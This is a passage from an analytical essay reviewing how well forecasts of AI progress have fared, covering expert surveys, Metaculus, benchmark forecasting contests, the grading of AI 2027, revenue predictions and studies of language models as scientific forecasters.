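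Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, and that new predictions looked just like old failures. The comparison with old failures is weaker than it sounds, because only predictions with dates before 2012 could count as failures. A 1980 prediction that AI was fifty years away could not. A forecaster can also say "twenty years" for decades without making a mistake, as the example of the project with an unknown number of tasks showed.

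Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts rested on an error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, points out that the published data did not divide people into these groups. The column Armstrong and Sotala used recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, with "expert authority" as one of eight options. An AI researcher who gave an argument could therefore count as a non-expert, while a journalist who relied on experts could count as an expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and at least three others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

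Armstrong then compared people by occupation:

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Each group contains few predictions, but the groups do seem to differ, so the original claim that experts and non-experts predict alike has no support. The finding that predicted dates vary widely still holds, because it never depended on the misread column. The preference for dates 10 to 25 years ahead also holds, except among "others". Nobody can say yet which group is the most accurate.

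The differences probably have a lot to do with who chooses to work on AGI or write about it. Someone who thinks AGI is centuries away is unlikely to make a career of it. Muehlhauser suspects that the whole collection has a similar bias, because people who expect AI soon are more likely to publish a prediction.

### Surveys of AI researchers

One way to reduce this bias is to ask researchers who have not volunteered an opinion. Katja Grace of AI Impacts did this in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the 2023 team contacted about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The invitation did not mention the dangers of AI, and the team paid participants. About 15% responded, which she considers typical or high for such a survey.

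The survey asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks a different group of respondents, chosen at random, when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table shows the year by which the combined forecast reaches 50%:

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | about 2061 | about 2138 |
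| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

In surveys of AI researchers, the forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task hardly changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months before October 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out during those 14 months.

The two sets of dates are hard to reconcile. Occupations are made up of tasks, yet the 2023 respondents expected machines to be able to do every occupation 69 years later than every task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the later date to the time an economy takes to adopt new technology. But respondents had instructions to "think feasibility, not adoption", which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI Impacts Survey*. The order of the questions may be a better explanation. People in the occupations group first gave dates for four particular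 jobs, then named a job they thought machines would take over especially late. They may then have felt that the date for all occupations had to be later still.

Smaller differences in question format also affect forecasts. Some respondents give the year by which they think something has a 50% chance of happening, while others are shown a year and give a probability, which tends to produce later dates. Each person also provides only three points, so analysts have to fit a curve to them and then combine thousands of curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined how these choices affect the results. He prefers to report that the median researcher gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Even this hides a lot of disagreement, since a quarter of the researchers gave full automation by 2048 a chance of 1% or less and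 another quarter gave it 60% or more.

It is too early to judge the researchers' predicted dates for human-level AI, but their forecast for mathematics was badly wrong. Todd reports that over 1,000 of them answered the December 2024 survey. Their median estimate was that AI would first solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. Someone with the same median who assumed a constant chance each year would have put the probability of a solution that soon at about 4%.

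LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025, was less pessimistic. It includes AI scientists, economists and people with good forecasting records. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or help substantially in solving one, by 2040. That works out at about 6% a year. This forecast is better than the researchers' 2054, but it covers an event that is easier to achieve.

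*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the panel's median date in spring 2026 was 2050 for an AI that outperforms the top 10% of specialists at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030 among people who chose to take its forecasting survey the year before. They were predicting AI better than humans at *every* cognitive task, which is a higher standard in most respects, so the definitions can't explain why their date is twenty years earlier. The gap probably reflects who answered, because people who already follow predictions of rapid progress are more likely to take a survey run by the project that wrote *AI 2027*.

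Grace doesn't think the researchers' forecasts are very reliable. On the AI Impacts page about the survey's methods, she recommends treating them as rough estimates, but she defends using them because every policy relies on some guess about the future. When nobody has a trustworthy model, she would rather use guesses from thousands of informed people than the unstated guess of whoever makes the policy.

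### The moving date on Metaculus

Metaculus has asked its users for years when the first general AI will arrive. Their combined forecast was 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023, according to *If Anyone Builds It*. Over those two years, the expected wait fell from 28 years to 10. To meet the Metaculus definition, a system must, among other things, pass a long Turing test and assemble a complicated model car from instructions, so slow progress in robotics could delay the date even if AI matched people at all office work.

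Good forecasters should sometimes change their estimates by this much, so such a large change doesn't by itself show that the earlier forecasts were worthless. Suppose that Metaculus's forecast in 2021 had been a 20% chance of AGI by 2033 (an invented figure). By 2023 its forecast was 50%. When calibrated forecasters call 100 events 20% likely, their estimates can later rise to 50% for at most 40 of them, because half of those 40 will happen, and that accounts for all 20 they expected. A rise from 20% to 50% is therefore compatible with good forecasting, though it would be a bad sign if estimates rose like this most of the time.

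Estimates in the 2023 survey of researchers moved in the same direction, but everyone had seen the same new language models, so the shift is not independent evidence that the forecasters had been wrong in the same way. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, prediction markets and models based on computing power both had central estimates in the 2030s by early 2026.

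### Forecasts that are almost due

A few people have kept nearly the same date for a long time. Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 on it. The bet's rules require two-hour interviews, so the 2025 results from five-minute tests don't settle it. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers check the shorter-range predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The predictions were surprisingly accurate, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate.

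Shane Legg of Google DeepMind has been almost as consistent. At the end of 2011, he wrote on his blog that he had not changed his forecast for human-level AGI, with 2025 as the most likely year and a mean of 2028. On 25 November 2026, he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 above 50%, provisionally at 65%, as Digg reported that month in "Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot". Hassabis has often said that he and Legg saw DeepMind, which they founded in 2010, as a twenty-year project. Hassabis's October 2026 forecast of AGI within three years, on his stricter definition, roughly fits that plan.

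If AGI arrives around the dates Legg and Kurzweil predicted, they will deserve some credit, but less than it might seem. The 95 predictions collected by Armstrong and Sotala cover most of the twenty-first century, so at least one was bound to be close to almost any arrival date. The two men's forecasts are also not independent, because Legg formed his view after reading Kurzweil's book. But they deserve more credit than a lucky guess, because both men reasoned from the growth of computing power and published their dates before the success of deep learning made AGI seem near.

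Other forecasts have already failed or may be impossible to score. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks as a miss Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his annual *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027". Lee notes that the report doesn't define AGI, so nobody has said what would count as a failure.

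### Flight, nuclear energy and spaceflight

Few forecasts about AGI have been settled, so both sides cite forecasts about other inventions. In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that even the inventors of a technology often think it is decades away shortly before they build it. He gave the example of Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, then flew with him in 1903. He also cited Enrico Fermi, who was 90% confident in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, then oversaw the first one in 1942.

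Yudkowsky argued that people say "fifty years" when they cannot see how to do something, and that not seeing how feels the same whether the invention is fifty years away or two. Outsiders are even less able to judge the timing, because they rely on what they know themselves, while an invention arrives when the best-informed team is ready. He thought confident predictions of timing were rarely possible more than a year or two ahead.

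*If Anyone Builds It* gives Wright's prediction as a thousand years, not fifty, and both versions come from recollections after the brothers had succeeded. Fermi's 90% confidence left a 10% chance of a chain reaction, which he called a remote possibility. The physicist Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if people may die of it. A 10% chance was a reason to prepare, even though Fermi thought a chain reaction would probably not happen.

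One of the Wright brothers was too pessimistic about flight, but other predictions have been too optimistic. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted controlled energy from nuclear fusion within two decades, and commercial fusion plants still do not exist. People are also still waiting for flying cars. Critics of Yudkowsky's kind of argument reply that anyone can choose the technology, the period and the measure to get the conclusion they want.

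In *Against AGI Timelines* (2023), Ben Landau-Taylor draws a broader lesson from spaceflight, whose early engineers described some machines that were later built and many that still have not been. Some forecasts were too pessimistic and others too optimistic. In 1956 Britain's Astronomer Royal, Richard Woolley, called space travel "utter bilge", and the Soviet Union launched Sputnik the next year. In 1969, just after the first Moon landing, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun presented a plan for landing people on Mars in 1982. He knew his subject far better than anyone yet knows AGI, and he could divide the mission into parts. He got the date wrong mainly because the American government would not pay for the mission. A forecaster with a full list of AGI's technical problems could get the date wrong for the same reason.

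Even when experts know exactly what has to be discovered, they can get the order wrong. Muehlhauser repeats a story about a lecture the mathematician David Hilbert gave in the early 1920s on three unproved statements. Hilbert expected everyone in the room to live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, some to see a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and none to see a proof of the third statement, which concerned a number built from the square root of 2. The proofs came in the reverse order. Mathematicians proved the third statement a few years later and Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994. The Riemann hypothesis was still open when Muehlhauser wrote in 2013, and Alpöge proved it with Claude in November 2026.

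### Counting technology forecasts

A fairer test is to take a complete list of old forecasts and count how many came true. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright had a panel of experts assess the list in 2002. Fewer than half of the innovations had arrived by 2000, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had. Kahn and Wiener were too confident overall, but they did best in the fields closest to AI. Albright thought that steady trends in the cost and performance of computers had helped them there.

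Other reviews also favour trends over judgment. Shannon Fye and colleagues found in "An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts" (2013) that quantitative methods did better than expert opinion, and that longer-range forecasts were less accurate. Béla Nagy and colleagues tested simple formulas on 62 technologies in "Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" (2013), using only the data from before each forecast. Formulas that assumed costs would fall steadily over time, or as production grew, predicted later costs quite well.

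These results give forecasters some reason to trust trends in computing power for a decade or so, but much less reason to trust a date for AGI. Nagy and colleagues predicted costs, which anyone could measure before and after the forecast, whereas nobody can yet measure how much effective compute, or how long a time horizon, AGI needs. Most of Kahn and Wiener's predictions were also easier to make than a forecast of AGI, because they concerned devices whose purpose and basic workings people already understood.

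## The record of short-range AI forecasts

Anyone who forecasts AI a year or two ahead soon finds out how wrong the forecast was. Since 2021, several groups have collected and scored such forecasts. The questions covered AI's test scores, its use in the economy, and scientific discoveries. The errors differ by type of question.

### Scores on benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, opened a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind, with $5,000 in prizes for each of four benchmarks. Forecasters predicted the best score any system would have reached by 30 June in each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a collection of competition problems compiled by Steinhardt's group. The best system at the time solved 6.9% of them. The forecasters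 expected 12.7% in 2022 and just over 50% in 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasts were so high.

On 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts came due, Google released a result of 50.3% on the MATH benchmark, a level forecasters had not expected until 2025. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that the forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. They expected 57.1%, and the best system got about 68%. They slightly underestimated progress on a video benchmark and overestimated it on a test that uses images altered to fool AI.

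Hypermind's website limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which made some of these misses look worse than they were. But Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, faced no such limit when Steinhardt paid it about $2,500 for a forecast. It gave only about a 25% chance that the best score on MATH would exceed 50.3% even in 2026.

Forecasters did better the following year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, with his reasons. According to his *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the actual MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. The MMLU score fell at the 66th percentile. The combined forecast on Metaculus was about as good. Most of Steinhardt's reasons also proved correct, although he forgot that developers would train larger models on more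 data. Two results are too few to show that he was calibrated, but they do show that someone could have forecast that year's progress from public information.

The largest comparison of specialists with generalists comes from the tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor cited as evidence of stubborn disagreement over extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people. Some were specialists in AI or other dangers, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records on questions that are mostly about politics and economics. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of them measured AI progress, and the table shows the chance that each group gave to what happened:

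| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Specialists and superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. The true ratio is much lower because the same improvements in language models raised all four results.

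Over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Although they underestimated some technologies, they overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air in 2024, predicting 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes when the actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. Still, extending a trend without any theory of its cause, which Deutsch compares to magic, was more accurate than the average participant's judgment.

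Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also disagreed about the Olympiad. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky expected sudden jumps. In late 2021 they looked for a question on which their views implied different odds. Christiano settled on an 8% chance that AI would win gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the contest's hardest problem, normally the sixth, by 2025. In July 2025, a Google DeepMind system solved the first five problems but missed the sixth, which was the hardest. It scored 35 points out of 42, which AI Forecast Ledger notes was enough for gold. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but both had thought gold unlikely, so the result favours him by only 2 to 1 if his figure was 16%, and it leaves their disagreement about smooth progress and jumps unresolved.

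### Were forecasters still too cautious?

By 2025 some forecasters had caught up. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the 421 people who answered a survey around the start of that year, the one with a median date of 2030 for AI better than humans at every task. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were close on most benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Forecast | Result |
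|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Some of these forecasts were easier to make than they look, because a new OpenAI model, o3, raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to about 72% soon after the survey opened, and later respondents could take that into account. But the errors on these five benchmarks were small compared with those of 2022, and one of the forecasts was too optimistic.

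The institute's expert panel, LEAP, did worse. Todd, a member of the panel, predicted in 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more than most other members expected. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, also well above the panel's average. AI reached 53% a year before that date.

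Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often chose a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how much scores would rise. When a model improves steadily, a rise from 2% to 4% tends to lead to one from 10% to 20%, but he had expected something more like 10% to 12%.

The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon went out of date even faster. From 20 April to 11 May 2026, members predicted the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The best measured horizon at the time was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a horizon of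 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Nearly all the growth the panel expected over eight months had appeared within 18 days of the survey's opening. One strong model can produce a jump like this even if the longer trend is steady, so the error looks larger than it would if METR tested new systems every week.

### Grading AI 2027

By contrast, *AI 2027* at first overestimated the pace of AI progress. The scenario, published in April 2025, included many figures so that it could be checked later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the figures for 2025 and estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, or about six months of the scenario's progress in nine months.

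Results varied widely around the average. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue (its current rate of earning extended to a full year) reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Investors valued the company at $500 billion in October, four months later than in the scenario. Computing power grew mostly as predicted, except perhaps in the largest single training run. AI sped up software research less than predicted, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had overestimated how much it was already helping at the start.

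The grade for time horizons depends on which curve counts as the prediction. Progress almost exactly matched the pace of a typical run of the group's 2025 model that fit the scenario's dates, but it was only 66% of the pace shown in a graph the group had published, which contained an error. The overall grade also depends on how the figures are combined. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the group preferred to average by category because almost half of the predictions concerned computing power.

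Later grades put the pace higher, at about 75% in a preliminary update in July 2026 and at 70–90% in Lifland and colleagues' August estimate. Kokotajlo and colleagues had already reported in April that AI's coding ability had improved faster over the winter than the group expected. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's findings at Anthropic that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Within a year, the forecasters had gone from overestimating AI to underestimating it. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a 1.7-fold speed-up by November.

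The forecasters graded their own work, and some of the quantities, such as how much AI speeds up research, are estimates. But they published the figures behind their grades, and the first grade was unflattering. Few people who make long-range predictions about AI have published as much that others can check.

### Money, work and public opinion

A forecaster can be right about what AI can do and wrong about how much people will use it. Forecasts of revenue have mostly been much too low:

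| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 (survey respondents) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 (LEAP members) | 4% | 5.7% |
| Share of Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem, end of 2025 (survey respondents) | 2% | about 0.6% |

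According to Epoch AI, many of the survey respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. It rose by a factor of about 4.8. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. Todd notes that the scenario has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Despite high revenue, AI has so far had no large effect on employment or economic output, which is what most forecasters expected. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one forecaster compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. He expected driverless cars to spread slowly because companies must deal with new regulations in each city. Public concern (the last row of the table) was the only quantity that survey respondents greatly overestimated.

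The heads of AI companies and other famous researchers have made bolder claims about work. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He didn't limit the claim to Anthropic. Six months later, many programmers were still writing their own code. Critics called the prediction false, and AI Forecast Ledger also marks it as a miss.

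In October 2026, Infobae reported in "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September..." that Anthropic had given this figure in a securities filing. The prediction came true for one company no more than a year after Amodei's deadline, and perhaps earlier. This is weak evidence about code elsewhere, and Anthropic is likely to use its own product more than other companies do.

AI can write 90% of the code without doing 90% of the work. According to the same filing, each Anthropic engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. If engineers had written all of the 2024 code themselves and were still writing just as much, AI's share would now be 44/45, or about 98%. Engineers also still direct the AI and review what it writes.

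Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar claim about medicine in 2016. He said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. By 2021 deep learning had not done so, and hospitals still needed radiologists, who also consult other doctors and carry out procedures. In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had meant only the reading of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The Swedish trial of breast screening gives him some support, but it tested radiologists who had AI's help and covered only one kind of scan.

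By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had judged five such claims and counted only one, the Olympiad gold medal, as correct. The site chooses the most attention-getting predictions, so its list is not a fair sample. It also counts Sam Altman's prediction about AI agents as wrong, although the OpenAI head had written only that they "may" join the workforce in 2025. Todd looked at the leaders' forecasts more generally and found them a little too optimistic. Developments they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. Amodei's claim fits that pattern if it counts only Anthropic's code.

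### Forecasting discoveries

A benchmark score can rise through many small improvements, whereas a discovery may depend on one idea. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives median probabilities of 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030. Todd estimated 7% by the end of 2027. OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem about a year after the survey, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed two months later.

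Those who gave low probabilities often pointed to how rarely anyone had solved one of these problems. Some thought that language models could not do such work and that AI would first need "entirely new architectures". This is the critics' first premise applied to mathematics, and it led to the wrong forecast. Claude, which found the Riemann proof with Alpöge, is a language model, and outsiders know of no fundamental change in its design. Others gave low numbers for a reason unrelated to AI, because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication.

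Forecasters on Metaculus had been more open to the idea. In late 2024, on a question in *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, 225 of them gave a 40% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem. They were predicting who would solve it, not when, which may have made an AI solution easier to imagine.

These questions concern a few famous problems in one field. A much larger test used AI models as the forecasters. For *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,760 scientific advances dating from January 2024 to March 2026. The natural science advances came from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and the AI advances came from lists of leading papers and benchmark results. Advances that appeared after a language model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end, aren't in those data, so a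 model without internet access has to forecast them.

Wu and colleagues turned the advances into 17,429 questions of four kinds and gave them to six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For advances after each model's cutoff, the results were:

- Asked whether a specific result would appear by a given date, the models did no better than guessing. The best was right 52.6% of the time. Answering "no" to every question would have been right 57% of the time.
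- Asked which of four methods would lead to an advance, they did much better. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.
- Asked to propose a method themselves, they often produced plausible ones that differed from what the scientists had done. GPT-5.4 got the highest score for matching the real method, 3.3 out of 10.
- Asked for a date, they answered too late. The median error ranged from four months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o.

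In one advance, published in December 2025, a new kind of drug made morphine and fentanyl relieve pain better in mice without worsening their side effects on the heart and breathing. GPT-5.4 rated this result unlikely by that date because the claim was so specific, and predicted it for November 2029.

The yes-or-no questions are harder than they sound because Wu and colleagues made false versions of many real findings by changing a detail. A forecaster who could reliably tell the real finding from the false one would already know much of what the experiment discovered. The models' failure therefore fits Popper's point that nobody can state future knowledge in advance, but it is not evidence that nobody can estimate how often such findings appear.

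The models' forecasts were late partly because of how the researchers chose the advances. Suppose a thousand possible discoveries are each equally likely to happen at any time in the next ten years. A forecaster who knows this can do no better than to predict five years for each. After two years, about 200 will have happened, on average after one year, so someone who checks only those 200 will find the forecasts four years too late on average. The study likewise included only advances that had appeared by March 2026, so it couldn't count any that the models expected too early. Giving the average date of the advances as every answer would have beaten every model, but no forecaster could have known that average beforehand.

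This selection can't explain every forecast that was too late. In April 2026, when the best score on a version of the OSWorld benchmark was 79.6%, Wu and colleagues asked the models when it would reach 83%. The score reached that level in May, earlier than any of the models predicted. This is only one question, but the researchers didn't know the answer when they asked it.

People seem to forecast better than the models. Given the same background material on 100 advances in AI, human participants answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 52.5%. The participants answered after the events and had to skip anything they recognized, so half-remembered news may have helped them. GPT-4o was also an old model by then. But *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) finds that Metaculus's best human forecasters were still ahead of individual AI systems in May 2026. The models' poor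 results are therefore weak evidence about the limits of human forecasting.

Narrower questions about research are easier to forecast. The statistical model in *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics* (2026) predicts which scientific concepts researchers will connect. Given one pair of concepts that later became connected and one that didn't, it ranks the first higher about 96% of the time. Most such connections are not breakthroughs, though, and many unconnected pairs are probably easy to rule out. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes small language models trained on examples with known results to predict which of two research ideas would work better. They beat much larger models without this training, which suggests that forecasting research is partly a skill that improves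 with feedback.

### From next year to AGI

In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Nuño Sempere, a member of Samotsvety, lists several reasons to doubt that skill at short-range questions carries over to AI's long-term future. One is that long-range forecasters lack feedback. Someone who predicts events next month can check the result and improve many times a year, while someone who predicts twenty years ahead has to wait twenty years to do so once.

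Short-range practice may teach bad habits. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice for forecasting next month but may be bad advice for forecasting 2045. Sempere gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. Until it happens, a forecaster who always says 0% has a better record than one who correctly says 2%. If it happens in the fiftieth year, the forecaster who said 2% moves slightly ahead, but the two forecasters' average Brier scores over the whole period (0.0196 for 2% and 0.02 for 0%) are too close to show which one to trust.

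He also doubts that forecasters have thought of the right possibilities. Forecasters can shift probability only among futures they have imagined, and few people foresaw the rise of large language models. Philip Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters famous, wrote in 2015 that he knew of no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and a few lucky hits. In his earlier work, experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast five years ahead.

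The scored forecasts give Sempere some support. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant relationship between people's accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their views about dangers to humanity by 2100. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. So a good record in 2025 doesn't show which group is closer to the right date for that milestone.

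Two people can agree about every benchmark and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it is several decades away. An important difference between them is how much they think a high benchmark score reveals about progress towards AGI, which no benchmark result can settle.

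Forecasting skill also transfers poorly between subjects. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast through 2026. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that Kokotajlo did well on technology, foreseeing chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, and later AI agents. He did badly on politics and culture, expecting a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines. *AI 2027* repeats the pattern. It predicted that China would merge its AI efforts by mid-2026, but the country's AI companies still compete. Governments can delay AGI, as the American government delayed von Braun's mission to Mars, so a forecaster who is good only at predicting technology may still get the date wrong.

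Sempere mentions some evidence on the other side, a later study by Tetlock in which experts forecast slow-changing features of world politics 25 years ahead. Their average Brier score was 0.07, which is good. But that score may not show much foresight, because if only 7% of the events happened, somebody who always answered 0% would have got the same score.

A better reply is that many AGI forecasts are no longer long-range. Sempere's points about feedback apply fully to a forecast for 2060, but Legg gives a 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028, and Hassabis expects AGI within three years. Forecasters have had several rounds of feedback on AI forecasts over periods that short. They have learned that they tend to underestimate AI's abilities, and that extrapolating steady trends is often more accurate than their judgment.

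Scored short-range forecasts provide feedback on how fast AI is improving, which matters for any forecast based on a trend. If someone expects a quantity to triple every year and it grows by a factor of 4.8 a year, as AI revenue did in 2025, her forecast will be too low by a factor of 1.6 after one year and about 10 after five. Her dates are off by much less. She expects a thousandfold increase to take 6.3 years, and it takes 4.4. A few years of scored forecasts would let her correct most of that error, but she would not learn from them whether AGI needs a thousandfold increase or a billionfold one, or whether it also needs something that the quantity doesn't measure.

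Sempere still thinks forecasting AI "does OK" compared with alternatives such as books about the abstract properties of intelligent machines, think-tank reports and online debate. For example, someone who uses scenarios instead of probabilities may be assuming even more about the future, and may have no way to notice when every scenario is wrong.

One question from the 2022 tournament will test both groups on AGI itself. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and specialists gave a 9% chance. If he does, the result will favour the specialists by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence.
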